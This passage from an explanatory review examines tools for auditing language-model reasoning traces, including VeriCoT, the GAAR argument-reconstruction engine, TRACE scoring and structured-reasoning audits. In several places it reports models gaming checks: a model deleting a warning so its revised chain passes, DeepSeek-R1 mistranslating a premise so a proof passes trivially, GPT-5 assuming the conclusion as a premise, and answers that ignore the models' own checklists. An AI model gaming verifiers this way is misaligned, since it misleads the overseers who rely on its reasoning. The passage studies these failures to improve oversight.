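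Other failures may come from the restatement or the translation. In a BioASQ example, the original conclusion was that connexin hemichannels, which are pores in cell membranes, can carry "various types of therapeutic molecules". VeriCoT restated this as a claim about macromolecules, which are very large. It then flagged the claim as a contradiction because the source describes the pores as passing molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass). The chain had mentioned macromolecules one step earlier, so the restatement is a possible reading, but the flag depends on that reading.

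Newer models translate better but still make many mistakes. When Wang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate contract clauses into logic, Z3 reached the correct label for 74.5 per cent of pairs. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the translator, accuracy was 45.3 per cent, lower than the 48 per cent from always choosing the most common label. The team concludes that translation is the main bottleneck.

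The solver did reduce the error that matters most in an audit, which is accepting a conclusion the text doesn't support. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made this error on 20.3 per cent of pairs when it read the contracts directly, and on 3.9 per cent when it translated them for Z3.

### When an added premise rescues a bad step

Suppose the lorry trace had dismissed the depot's note with "that won't affect us, so three lorries". To support this step, a language model could add the premise "the repair finishes before Thursday". Nothing in the trace contradicts the premise, and the step now follows, so VeriCoT would pass the step. The solver can reject a premise that conflicts with the established statements, but it can't check whether a consistent premise is true.

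Something similar happens in one of the VeriCoT paper's examples. Alice has paid Bob for agricultural labour, and the question is whether section 3306(c)(1) of the tax code applies. The reference text states only that the section applies to agricultural labour. One step in the chain is that it covers *all* agricultural labour. VeriCoT added the premise that anyone who performs agricultural labour is covered, labelled it common sense and passed the step. The premise only repeats the step, and a lawyer should decide whether a tax rule has exceptions.

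That chain failed anyway, because its next sentence was a warning that "there might be jurisdictional implications" and VeriCoT couldn't translate a mere possibility. The team gave the model this feedback and asked it to revise its reasoning. The model deleted the warning, which an auditor would have wanted to see, and the new chain passed.

Revision can also leave a conflict in place. After VeriCoT flagged the chain about hemichannels, the model wrote a new one in which a particular type, Cx43, carries macromolecules, and this version passed. But its formulas still imply that nothing above 1,000 daltons can enter a hemichannel, that Cx43 is a hemichannel, and that every macromolecule is heavier than 1,000 daltons. Together with the claim that Cx43 carries macromolecules, these are consistent only if there are no macromolecules. The solver finds no contradiction because no formula implies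 that any exist.

Across the three collections, a round of revision based on feedback, without the judge, raised the share of chains that passed by 8 to 15 percentage points. The share of right answers changed much less, falling by 1.7 points on ProofWriter and rising by 0.6 on BioASQ and 1.4 on SARA.

Feng and colleagues have a good reply to the worry about rescued steps. VeriCoT lists the premises it adds, so a person only has to judge them, not find them. A manager who sees the premise "the repair finishes before Thursday" can phone the depot to check it, but couldn't tell from "so three lorries" alone that the step depends on the repair.

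This reply works only if a person can review the whole list. The judge model marked 87 to 96 per cent of the premises attributed to a source as present in that source. It rated 84 to 93 per cent of the common-sense premises as acceptable, but only 77 to 81 per cent as necessary. By that rating, about a fifth are unnecessary, such as the statement that a mouse and a tiger are different animals. On the tax questions, it rated about one in six common-sense premises as unacceptable. These are a language model's judgements, and the team did not test whether people reject the bad premises. The annotators who accepted a model's suggested labels too readily give some reason to doubt that people always would.

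The reply also fails if the translation builds in the missing premise without listing it. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) describes a problem with the premise that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and the conclusion that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. To connect them, a solver needs a rule that medals won at the place where an event is held are won at that event. DeepSeek-R1 instead translated the premise as if it already mentioned the Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. The proof was valid and no added premise appeared. A second model checking the translation missed the change, and a person reading the premises in English would have missed it too.

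GPT-5 handled the same problem more openly. It translated the premise correctly, couldn't complete the proof, and added the conclusion as a premise, but then answered "uncertain". In 909 runs that separated translation from proof, GPT-5 added premises 107 times, despite instructions not to. Kim and colleagues analysed 105 of these cases and found that GPT-5 had assumed the conclusion in 59. They found little evidence of such behaviour when the models translated and proved in a single pass.

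A solver could catch the crudest common-sense premises added to rescue a step by testing whether they entail the step without any of the earlier statements. This test would flag the tax premise, which only repeats its step. To catch a mistranslation like DeepSeek-R1's, the auditor would need to see each formula translated back into plain words beside the original sentence.

### Completing enthymemes and argument graphs

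Two 2026 studies by Feng and Hunter test whether generated premises help a solver recognise how ordinary claims are related. In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026), they started with pairs of a premise and a claim. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote one, two or three statements leading from the premise to the claim. Software converted each sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, and the graph into a logical formula. It treated parts of two formulas as the same if their wording was similar enough, so "a tiger is walking" can support "a tiger is moving". A solver then tested whether the claim followed.

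The data are short stories with a missing middle and arguments from online debates, each with a human-written candidate for the missing premise. The table shows the share of 250 claims that the system recognised as following from the premises.

| Premise supplied | Stories | Debate arguments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.496 | 0.276 |
| The collection's own | 0.520 | 0.292 |
| One generated statement | 0.624 | 0.480 |
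| Two generated statements | 0.660 | 0.496 |
| Three generated statements | 0.716 | 0.560 |

The first two rows cast doubt on the rest. Half of the story endings counted as following with no connecting premise, and adding the correct human-written premise made almost no difference. The formulas are mainly lists of facts joined by "and", so a claim counts as following roughly when each of its facts resembles one in the premises. Longer chains contain more facts to match, which could raise the score even if the reasoning is poor.

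As a control, Feng and Hunter generated statements that led away from the claim. With three statements, the system's best F1 for recognising these cases was 0.75 on stories and 0.72 on debates. For recognising claims that did follow, its best scores were 0.67 and 0.58. The two kinds of case were equally common, so a program that always answered "follows" would also score 0.67 at recognising claims that did follow. The study compared fixed candidates and did not test whether the system could find a good premise unaided.

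In the second study, *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) used 112 short argumentative texts that experts had already drawn as graphs. Feng and Hunter took 420 pairs of segments, split equally between support, attack and no relation, and treated support as entailment and attack as contradiction. Guessing would label 33 per cent of the pairs correctly. The system labelled 42.6 per cent correctly with no added premises, about 51 per cent with one, and 55.5 per cent with four. A fifth premise slightly lowered the score.

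These scores don't show that the system can work out the relation from the text. The prompt already labeled each pair as a support or an attack, and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote no premises for unrelated pairs. An auditor who used it this way would be telling the model that a step is correct and then asking for a reason to believe it.

The longer completions also commit the writer to more claims. In one text, the writer argues that landfills are a bad way to handle rubbish because they smell. The single generated premise is that odour is a negative environmental impact, which is close to what the writer probably meant. The longer completion contains the premises that odour indicates poor decomposition, that decomposition releases harmful gases, that these gases pollute the air, and that air pollution harms human health. An auditor might reject one of these premises and conclude that the argument fails,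 even though the writer only complained about the smell.

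## Rebuilding whole arguments: the GAAR engine

GAAR (Generalized Automatic Argument Reconstruction) rewrites a whole argument as a numbered list of premises and a conclusion, whereas VeriCoT and the systems by Feng and Hunter keep the original statements and fill the gaps between them. This format is closer to what an auditor would like to read instead of a trace. Ryu, Chu and colleagues designed GAAR for essays and debates (*Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, 2026), so its results apply to traces only indirectly.

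### DeepA2 and AAR

Betz and Richardson (2021), in *DeepA2*, trained a small language model to turn short texts into valid arguments. In their example, a writer argues that destroying human embryos is unethical because killing innocent human beings is wrong. One reconstruction adds the premise that a human embryo is an innocent human being. Another adds only that killing a human embryo is wrong if killing innocent human beings is. Betz and Richardson consider both legitimate. An auditor would learn more from the first reconstruction, because its added premise is the claim people dispute.

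They want a reconstruction to be a good argument, which includes being valid, and also to account for the original text. These goals can conflict. In another of their examples, the writer argues that if an animal is not like us, there is "no reason" to experiment on it, and if it is like us, we ought not to. In the reconstruction, the experiment is *wrong* in both cases. The reconstruction is valid, but it changes the writer's first claim, because having no reason to do something doesn't make it wrong.

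To make training data, Betz and Richardson used software that built valid arguments from templates, then wrote a text for each one, leaving out premises and adding irrelevant sentences. About 70 per cent of the trained model's reconstructions were valid. When the team ran 16 different sequences of steps on each text, at least one produced a valid argument for virtually every text. But the model had learned to turn any text into a valid argument, even when the text's reasoning was fallacious. The team found that disagreement between the reconstructions of a text was a weak sign of a fallacy. Predictions based on such signs were only 10 per cent more accurate than chance.

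Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewScore*, built AAR (Automatic Argument Reconstruction) to find peer reviewers' criticisms that rest on false premises. A large language model drafts a reconstruction, a logic solver checks its validity, and a second model call judges its fidelity to the text. If the draft fails either check, the model tries again, up to ten times. This feedback raised the share of valid reconstructions from 89.5 to 100 per cent, and people's average rating of their fidelity from 2.91 to 4.47 out of 5.

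In one case, a reviewer suggested that a less resource-intensive variant of a method "would be interesting" to see. The draft made without feedback concluded that the authors *should* have tried it. The argument was valid, but its conclusion was stronger than what the reviewer had said. The version made with feedback restored the milder claim.

The loop can also lose content. Another reviewer complained that a paper left open whether the model could split up unfamiliar problems and what made it combine the partial answers correctly. AAR's final version asserts only the complaint about splitting, probably because this was enough to prove that the paper "lacks insights on key questions". The team counted this version as faithful.

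Splitting criticisms into premises brought models' judgements of factual correctness closer to those of human experts. When models rated each criticism as a whole, their agreement with experts was poor, with a weighted kappa of 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.18 for GPT-5. When experts and models rated each premise and the team combined the ratings, kappa rose to 0.40 and 0.35, respectively. The experts rated premises only if they had given the reconstruction at least 4 out of 5 for fidelity, so the gain depends on having a good reconstruction.

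### Four errors and a longer loop

AAR did much worse on general arguments than on peer reviews. Ryu and colleagues identified four recurring errors and changed the loop to prevent them. The medicine example below is theirs, and the others are illustrations.

| Error | Example | GAAR's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Overgeneralized premise | "This medicine reduces cold symptoms" becomes "All medicines reduce cold symptoms" | The judge checks accuracy |
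| Missing premise | A reviewer makes two complaints and the reconstruction asserts one | The judge checks completeness |
| Superfluous premise | A columnist's jibe about "Big Brother" becomes a premise | The judge checks parsimony, and a solver removes unused premises |
| Inductive argument recast as deductive | "The last five repairs took a week, so this one probably will" becomes "All repairs take a week, so this one will" | The model receives templates for several types of argument |

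GAAR works as follows:

1. A language model looks for fallacies. Some are formal, meaning that the logical form is faulty, as in "If it is snowing, it is cold. It is cold. So it is snowing." Others are informal, such as concluding from one dog bite that all dogs are vicious.
2. The model drafts premises and a conclusion. It has the list of fallacies and templates for deduction, induction, analogy and abduction (inference to the best explanation).
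3. It translates the draft into first-order logic, with a key that matches each symbol to a phrase.
4. A solver tests validity. If the draft is invalid, the model returns to step 2.
5. The solver prunes the list, removing any premise that no valid proof of the conclusion uses.
6. The model translates the remaining formulas back into English, to make the logical structure clearer.
7. A model acting as judge compares this English version with the original text for accuracy, completeness and parsimony. If it fails on any of them, the judge's comments go back to step 2.

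The test in step 4 is whether the premises $P_1, \dots, P_n$ could all be true while the conclusion $C$ is false. The argument is valid if the solver finds that no assignment of truth values satisfies

$$P_1 \wedge P_2 \wedge \dots \wedge P_n \wedge \neg C$$

GAAR skips the validity test and the pruning for arguments with formal fallacies, because a faithful version of an invalid argument should stay invalid. This makes the first step important. One writer in the dataset argues that if there were no moral absolutes, cultures would disagree widely about matters such as punishment; they do disagree, so there are no moral absolutes. GAAR treated this as a formal fallacy, with the same form as the argument about snow. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* points out that inferences to the best explanation also have this form and are important in science, medicine and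 law. With GAAR's template for abduction, the same text would produce a valid argument.

Reasoning models often use this form of argument when looking for a cause. For example, a chain of thought might include "If the cache were stale, the page would show the old price. It does, so the cache is stale." This could be a mistake or a sensible diagnosis, depending on what else could explain the old price. An auditor has to check for other explanations whichever label GAAR assigns.

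### A worked example

Ryu and colleagues illustrate each stage with a short argument from a debating handbook. The writer argues that we allow contraception, that abortion also prevents the development of a potential human being, and that we should therefore allow abortion. The writer adds that the analogy is even closer for the morning-after pill.

GAAR first flagged an informal fallacy, false equivalence. It then drafted six premises, including a rule that if two practices both prevent a potential human being from developing, and we allow one, we should allow the other. The argument was valid, and the solver removed the premise about the morning-after pill because it was unused. The judge then rejected the rule as too general, because it would also cover abstinence. The judge also noted that the conclusion had become "we allow abortion", when the writer meant that we should allow it.

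The second round produced the final version:

1. We allow contraception.
2. Contraception prevents the development of a potential human being.
3. Abortion prevents the development of a potential human being.
4. If both do so, they are relevantly similar in that respect.
5. If they are relevantly similar in that respect and we allow contraception, we should allow abortion.
6. So we should allow abortion.

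This reconstruction is easier to check than the original paragraph. Someone who rejects the argument can see that they probably disagree with premise 5. The judge was right about abstinence and "should".

But the result no longer mentions the morning-after pill. The draft premise compared the pill with early abortion in English, but its formula stated only that the pill had "the morally relevant property". The proof didn't need that premise, so the solver discarded it. The writer's closest case was lost partly because of a poor translation, and the judge still passed the result as complete. Auditors should be able to see the premises removed in step 5, since an unused premise may be a point that the translation failed to connect to the rest of the argument.

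### Validity without fidelity

To compare systems, the team gave a language model pairs of reconstructions of the same text and asked which was more faithful. The table shows how often each system beat GAAR, leaving out ties. A figure below 50 means GAAR won more often.

| System | Valid reconstructions | Untied comparisons won against GAAR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 40.8% | 26.4% |
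| Qwen3-235B, prompted | 39.2% | 32.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted, without reasoning | 59.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted, with reasoning | 60.8% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.2, prompted, without reasoning | 51.7% | 46.2% |
| GPT-5.2, prompted, highest effort | 80.8% | 48.8% |
| AAR | 100% | 21.4% |
| GAAR with Walton's 60 schemes | 100% | 46.5% |
| GAAR with four broad types | 100% | – |

AAR has perfect validity but the worst fidelity in the table. A valid reconstruction can therefore differ greatly from what the writer argued, and an auditor who trusted the solver's validity check could approve an argument the writer didn't make.

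The 100 per cent scores follow from the design of the loops, which send invalid drafts back for revision. GAAR leaves formal fallacies invalid on purpose, so its figure presumably excludes them. The validity test inside the loop is also more lenient than the one for prompted models. It lets the model add any formula that the proof is missing, whereas the instructions for testing prompted models forbid adding or changing premises. The loop also runs its test before translating the argument back into English, and doesn't retest the version that people read.

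GAAR's lead in fidelity over the best prompted model is too small to be meaningful. The validity percentages are all consistent with a sample of 120 arguments. If that is the sample size, the margin of error on a win rate is at least nine percentage points either way, so GPT-5.2's 48.8 per cent is indistinguishable from a tie. A good model with a good prompt seems to be about as faithful as the full engine, and the engine's advantage is in validity. Walton's catalogue of schemes brought no clear benefit over the four broad types.

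Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran GAAR, served as the judge inside its loop, and judged the comparisons. GAAR had therefore already revised its work until the same model approved it. This could favour GAAR, because the model may prefer its own style and may overlook distortions in the comparisons that it had already missed in the loop.

A human expert checked a sample of the judge's decisions and considered 89.5 per cent of them correct. This offers limited reassurance, because the expert reviewed decisions the model had already made, and people tend to go along with a suggested answer. The team also used only one expert and doesn't report the number of pairs. Even so, random mistakes by the judge would pull win rates towards 50 per cent, so they can't explain AAR's 21.4 per cent.

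There is also some evidence against strong favouritism. When the team ran GAAR on different models and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rank the results, it ranked GPT-5.2's reconstructions well above its own, with scores of 1,131 and 976 on a scale like the one for chess ratings. The team still chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to build its dataset because the model cost less than a quarter as much to run.

The judging instructions also differ. Inside the loop, the judge applies the principle of charity and prefers "the strongest sensible reading" of an ambiguous passage, but in the comparisons it must penalise any reconstruction that repairs the writer's logic. The stricter standard suits an audit better and would make sense inside the loop as well.

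Tests of GAAR's parts suggest that fidelity depends heavily on the inner judge. Without any fidelity check, GAAR still produced only valid arguments, but it won just 25.3 per cent of untied comparisons against the full version. With a single general criterion in place of the three specific ones, it won 38.2 per cent. Turning off the handling of fallacies did the most harm to arguments with formal fallacies, where the reduced version won 26.4 per cent of comparisons with the full one. As in the main comparison, these results are weakened by using the same model as the judge and inside the loop.

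### The premise that makes any argument valid

An inductive argument isn't valid as it stands, because its premises can be true and its conclusion false. GAAR makes it valid by adding a connecting premise, "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true":

$$(P_1 \wedge P_2 \wedge \dots \wedge P_n) \rightarrow C$$

This works for every argument, however bad. The CAUL OER Collective's *Implicit premises*, a textbook chapter, has the example "Fish can't ride bicycles. Therefore the moon isn't made of green cheese." Adding "If fish can't ride bicycles, then the moon is not made of green cheese" makes it valid. The argument is no better than before, but a reader can now judge whether the conclusion follows from the original premise by judging that one added line.

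The team had GPT-5.2 plant fallacies in some texts, including an appeal to the authority of the immunologist Anthony Fauci. From that text, GAAR produced the premise that if Fauci states that a free society can't force people into medical procedures, then mandatory vaccination should be rejected. A reader might overlook the appeal to authority in a long essay, but few people would accept it as a rule when it is stated on its own line.

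Govier is more critical and objects in *The Problem of Missing Premises* that the connecting premise only repeats the argument, so anyone who can assess the premise could have assessed the argument without it.

In the lorry trace, GAAR could get from "one lorry is in repair" to "only two lorries will run on both days" by adding the premise "If one of the three lorries is in repair, only two will run on both days." The resulting argument is valid and faithful to the trace, but it doesn't show the manager what to check. GAAR could instead add the premises that the repair will last past Friday and that the firm can't hire a replacement. A solver would accept either version, but the second is more useful for an audit because the manager could settle each of its premises with a phone call.

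Another option is to add a more general premise. The textbook suggests starting with the connecting premise and widening it as far as it stays believable. For "It is Friday night, so Jerry will end up drunk", it recommends "Jerry gets drunk every Friday night" over "Everyone gets drunk on Friday nights". A general premise is easier to test because people can look for counterexamples. But Govier points out that the writer may never have accepted such a broad premise, in which case a counterexample would refute a claim that only the analyst made.

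GAAR instructs its judge to replace a general rule with a statement about the particular case, unless the writer intended the rule. This is fair to the writer, but it pushes GAAR towards connecting premises. In the contraception argument, the judge identified abstinence as a counterexample to the general rule. The repaired premise mentions only contraception and abortion, so abstinence is no longer a counterexample. A critic would still want to ask why the reasoning applies to abortion and not to abstinence, but nothing in the final list prompts that question.

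Adding a connecting premise can also make a good inductive argument look bad. For example, the last five repairs each took a week, so this one probably will too. The connecting premise "If the last five repairs each took a week, this one will" could be false, and a strict auditor might reject the argument because of it. Govier replies that a false connecting premise has no bearing on the merits of an argument that was never meant to be deductive. The auditor should judge how likely the conclusion is given the evidence, and a solver's verdict of "valid" doesn't help with that.

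Some connecting premises are true but trivial. One of AAR's reconstructions includes the premise that if a paper fails to provide insights on key questions, then it lacks insights on key questions. Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that such premises are common and give them no weight when averaging an argument's premise scores. A display for auditors could collapse them.

Labeling the added premises by type would help auditors. Pastor and Oostdijk separate missing facts, such as "the repair will last past Friday", from rules that justify a step. An auditor can look up the facts but has to judge whether each rule is reasonable. GAAR lists both as premises without distinguishing them.

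### From 270 words to a long trace

Ryu and colleagues used GAAR to build Arguinas, a dataset of 3,175 arguments with their reconstructions. Language models wrote more than half of the arguments, and the rest come from debating handbooks, a debate website, New York Times opinion pieces and a collection of persuasive writing. On average, an argument has about 270 words and its reconstruction has eight premises, 41 per cent of them implicit. For each implicit premise, about three per argument, an auditor would have to ask both whether it is true and whether the writer relied on it.

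The number of premises grows more slowly than the length of the text. Entries from the 1950 debating handbook average 43 words and 5.6 premises, while the New York Times pieces average 398 words and 8.1 premises. If the same pattern held for traces, an auditor would have much less to read. It may not hold, because the New York Times pieces are much shorter than a trace with hundreds of steps and usually defend one position throughout.

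The pruning method won't scale in its present form. It checks every subset of the premises, from the smallest up, to find those that prove the conclusion. A list of $n$ premises has $2^n - 1$ non-empty subsets, which is 255 for eight premises and more than a billion for 30. A faster program could look for just one sufficient set, but it might discard an independent reason for the same conclusion, as AAR did with the reviewer's second complaint.

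Contradictions are a more serious problem. In classical logic, anything follows from premises that contradict each other. If the list of premises keeps both "three lorries are running" and "only two lorries are running", the solver's formula has no solution, whatever the conclusion is. GAAR's code would then label the argument valid whether the answer was "yes" or "no". Unlike VeriCoT, it doesn't first check that the premises are consistent. Contradictions are probably rare in a short essay but common in a long trace.

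GAAR's translations into logic may also be less reliable on traces. A human expert found 207 of 209 translations correct, far better than the results for contract clauses. One likely reason is that GAAR translates sentences that the model has just written in "if … then" form. Producing those sentences from the original text is harder. For a trace, it requires deciding which of several calculations were later abandoned, and a solver can't check that decision.

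The parsimony rule would remove much of what an auditor may want from a trace. The judge excludes paraphrases, supporting examples and anything else unnecessary to the conclusion. In a trace, the judge would also exclude self-checks, doubts, rival answers and a stray remark about promoting a haulage company.

GAAR would therefore fit best after another tool has mapped the trace and folded the abandoned branches. The remaining argument might have ten or twenty steps, not much longer than the arguments in Arguinas. Each premise would also need a link back to the sentences it came from. Ryu and colleagues didn't test GAAR on traces or check whether its lists help people find mistakes.

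Arguinas is mainly for training models. Two small Qwen3 models that trained on it before learning seven critical-thinking tasks did better on six of the tasks than versions with any other preparation, and came second on the seventh. After training on Arguinas, Qwen3-8B wrote valid reconstructions 95 per cent of the time, compared with 25.8 per cent when it was only prompted. But the judge found the prompted model's reconstructions more faithful in 64 per cent of untied comparisons between the two.

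## Training models to write in a checkable structure

Every method so far tries to recover the argument from a finished text. The alternative is to train a model to write in a form that a program or a person can check directly, without guessing which sentence supports which. However, a model rewarded for using that form may learn it without the reasoning that should accompany it.

### A score for argument-like form

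*TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) introduces a score for how closely a trace resembles a well-built argument. An unrelated paper with the same acronym, *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026), proposes a format for recording the reasons behind an AI agent's decisions and claims no results for it.

Kim and Yang trained a small classifier to give each sentence any of eight labels. Six come from Toulmin's layout: claim, data (his grounds), warrant, backing, qualifier and rebuttal. The other two come from the psychologist John Flavell's work on how people keep track of their own thinking. "Wait, I need to be more careful" is monitoring, and "which is correct" is evaluation. The score has two parts:

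- **State validity**, $V$, depends on the labels within each sentence. Claim, data, warrant, backing and evaluation are allowed alone, as are five pairs of them. A plain claim scores 1 and a claim with a qualifier 0.5. A sentence that only monitors, qualifies or rebuts scores 0.
- **Transition coherence**, $C$, depends on how one sentence leads to the next. Moving from data or a warrant to a claim is good. Moving from one expression of hesitation to another is bad, as is following a rebuttal with a rebuttal.

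$$\mathrm{TRACE} = 0.7\,V + 0.3\,C, \qquad C = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{N_{\text{good}} - N_{\text{bad}}}{N_{\text{total}}} + 1\right)$$

Here the $N$s count the good, bad and total transitions. The first five sentences of the lorry trace are two pieces of data and three claims, and they end in the wrong answer, "yes". On their own they score about 0.89. The complete trace ends in the right answer but scores about 0.83, if the self-check counts as evaluation and "Wait, the depot's note says one lorry is in repair" counts as a rebuttal. The sentence that corrects the answer therefore lowers the score. It is odd for a score based on Toulmin's layout to penalise qualifiers and rebuttals, since he treated them as parts of a careful argument.

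### What the 0.74 correlation means

Kim and Yang scored 26,320 traces from seven models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, on up to 100 questions from each of 39 benchmarks. The scores correlated with accuracy at 0.74. But each of the 273 points behind that figure is one model's average on one benchmark. Easy benchmarks probably produce both more right answers and less hesitation, which would give a high correlation even if the score couldn't be used to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

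The differences between individual traces are much smaller. Traces with right answers scored on average only 0.04 to 0.07 higher than traces with wrong ones, depending on the field. The score also does not reliably rank models by accuracy on the same questions. On the AIME competition problems, DeepSeek-R1 was right 92 per cent of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 32 per cent, yet both had an average score of 0.58.

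The correlation is probably also inflated, because the team tried many ways of dividing transitions into good and bad and kept the one that correlated best with accuracy on these benchmarks. The labels are uncertain too. The classifier's average F1 against human annotators was 0.67, and it did worst on warrants (0.55), which are often what an auditor most needs to find.

One of the team's own examples shows that a well-formed reasoning trace can be unsound. Asked whether oxygen reacts faster or slower in acidic solutions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned smoothly from the false premise that extra protons speed up the reaction, double-checked itself, and gave the wrong answer in a trace that scored 0.86.

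In the other example, GPT-oss-20B correctly diagnosed a young man with six weeks of psychotic symptoms, and its trace scored 0.42. Kim and Yang attributed the correct diagnosis to recall, but the model had ruled out a brief reactive psychosis because the case mentioned no stressor, and schizophrenia because six weeks was too short. The two sentences ruling out these alternatives each scored 0, even though doctors ought to reason this way.

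So argument-like form is weak evidence of a sound argument. A low score might still help an overseer looking for hesitation decide which traces to read first.

### Using the score as a reward

Kim and Yang also used the score to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. They tested it on new problems of the same kind (GSM8K) and on school science questions (ARC-Challenge).

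| Reward | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 74.8% | 55.8% |
| Right answers and length | 77.9% | 57.9% |
| Right answers, length and TRACE | 84.7% | 59.9% |

The gain on GSM8K is large, and both trained versions had the same reward for length, so longer traces probably don't explain it. But the team reports only one figure for each reward and doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. The model also may not have learned to argue better, since a small model could gain as much by wasting less of its trace on repeated hesitation.

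### Steps with names, inputs and outputs

A less ambitious format only labels each step by type. In *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to write each step like a line of code, with a function name, inputs and outputs. No computer runs this code, so a step can contain any reasoning. But the function names come from a short list for each task, which lets a program search the trace and count its steps.

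The main test was on medical calculations, in which a model reads a patient's notes and applies rules or a formula from the question. Here is an invented trace for a score that gives one point for each of three signs:

| Function | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| `analyze_input` | The question and notes | Three rules: temperature above 38 °C, heart rate above 90, more than 20 breaths a minute |
| `get_data` | Temperature rule, notes | 39.1 °C |
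| `evaluate_rule` | Temperature rule, 39.1 °C | 1 point |
| `get_data` | Breathing rule, notes | 24 breaths a minute |
| `evaluate_rule` | Breathing rule, 24 | 1 point |
| `sum_rules` | 1, 1 | 2 points |

One of the team's audits compares the number of rules in the first output with the number of `evaluate_rule` steps. This trace has three rules but only two evaluations, so it fails, and a reader can quickly see that the model skipped the heart rate. If the patient's heart rate was 80, the skipped rule would have added nothing and the answer is still right, so someone who only compared answers would miss the omission. The same omission could produce a wrong answer for a patient with a heart rate of 110.

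The table gives results for four of the hand-written audits.

| Audit | Traces that failed | Right answers among failures | Right answers among passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules: one evaluation per rule | 14.0% | 21% | 47% |
| Rules: points added correctly | 20.3% | 26% | 48% |
| Formulas: output in the right format | 22.0% | 77% | 86% |
| Formulas: arithmetic exactly right | 49.0% | 84% | 83% |

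More than half of the rule-question traces that passed the audit still had wrong answers, so passing is weak evidence that an answer is correct, although failing is a useful warning. The arithmetic audit flagged half of the formula traces for discrepancies that didn't affect the result, because it requires exact equality while the benchmark accepts answers within a tolerance.

These audits mostly check whether a step is present, not whether it is right. A trace that took the temperature from the wrong day would pass the audit in the example. Leng and colleagues prompted an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B model to use the format. Only 1.6 per cent of its traces failed the audit for one evaluation per rule, yet only 31 per cent of its answers were right. It wrote all the steps but got many of them wrong. The team compares audits to software tests, which can also miss problems that nobody thought to test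 for.

### Audits learned from typical traces

Someone has to write these audits by hand for each task. The team also tried learning audits from a collection of traces, without labels showing which answers were right. They reduced each trace to its sequence of function names and fitted simple statistical models that estimate, for example, how often `evaluate_rule` follows `get_data`. Traces with sequences in the least probable third fail, those in the most probable third pass, and the rest get no verdict.

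With one such model, answers to formula questions were right 97 per cent of the time in the most typical third and 72 per cent in the least typical third. On rule questions, the simplest model separated a group with 57 per cent of answers right from one with 32 per cent right.

Typical traces aren't always correct, however. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote the traces for the rule questions, 33 per cent of the most typical third were right, against 47 per cent of the least typical third, though the difference could be due to chance. A model that often makes mistakes will have typical mistakes. This kind of audit could also flag a correction that is unusual but excellent.

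The format had little effect on overall accuracy. Across all ten benchmarks, the semi-structured model scored less than one point higher than a model trained to write ordinary chains of thought. It did better on rule questions (43.2 per cent against 38.4) and formula questions (83.6 against 75.9), but four points worse on GPQA's science questions. Part of the gain on medical questions may come from better examples, because the semi-structured model learned from Claude's traces, while the other model learned from the benchmark's own solutions.

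### Graphs that a program can run

In *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026), models write a graph that a program runs to get the answer. Each node is a number from the problem or an operation on earlier nodes. For the lorry question, the graph could multiply two lorries by 100 boxes, two trips and two days. A reader could check the answer, 800, in seconds. But the reader couldn't tell from a bare "2" why there are two lorries, and the graph has no place for the premise that the repair will last.

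The team trained four models with two to four billion parameters. It first trained them to imitate example graphs, then used reinforcement learning to reward valid format, correct answers and overlap with a reference graph. It used similar rewards for logical proofs. The table shows average scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Collection | Ordinary chain, imitation | Ordinary chain, reinforcement learning | Graph, both stages |
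|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k+ (altered grade-school problems) | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| iGSM (artificial word problems) | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Entailment (science proofs) | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| ProofWriter (puzzle proofs) | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.19 |

In some settings, the graphs were also about six times shorter than the text from ordinary reinforcement learning. Scoring on the two proof collections gives the graph method an advantage, because a proof counts only if it matches the reference and the reward encouraged such matches. On MATH the method did very badly. Senatorov and colleagues attribute this partly to memorised solutions, which help models that write freely. Another likely reason is that many competition problems don't reduce to a few arithmetic operations.

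### Whether the answer follows the structure

When a program runs the graph, the answer comes from the graph by design. In many other systems, the model fills in a structure and then writes the answer itself. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested whether that answer depends on the structure, a property called causal faithfulness. They had 12 models fill in a structure such as a marking checklist, then edited the structure and asked the models for the answer again.

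On the fact-checking task, answers matched the models' own checklists 72 per cent of the time on average, but they matched both before and after an edit to the checklist only 49 per cent of the time. Two of the other three tasks had similar gaps. Models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one, so a teacher who fixes a mistake in the checklist can't assume the mark will change.

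When Somov and colleagues had a program calculate the answer from the checklist, the gap mostly fell below three points. That is a good reason to have a program do the last step wherever possible. Doing so guarantees that the answer follows from the structure, though the model may still have chosen the entries to suit an answer it already had. Telling models more firmly to follow the checklist did not reliably help. Training them on examples of following edits helped on some tasks, but in one case it raised fact-checking accuracy from 63 to 92 per cent without making the model more responsive to edits.

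Senatorov and colleagues ran the same kind of test on their graph models, which for this test also wrote an answer after each graph. Reinforcement learning increased the share of answers that matched the graph both before and after an edit. On MATH, the share rose from 21 to 40 per cent, with smaller gains on iGSM and ProofWriter.

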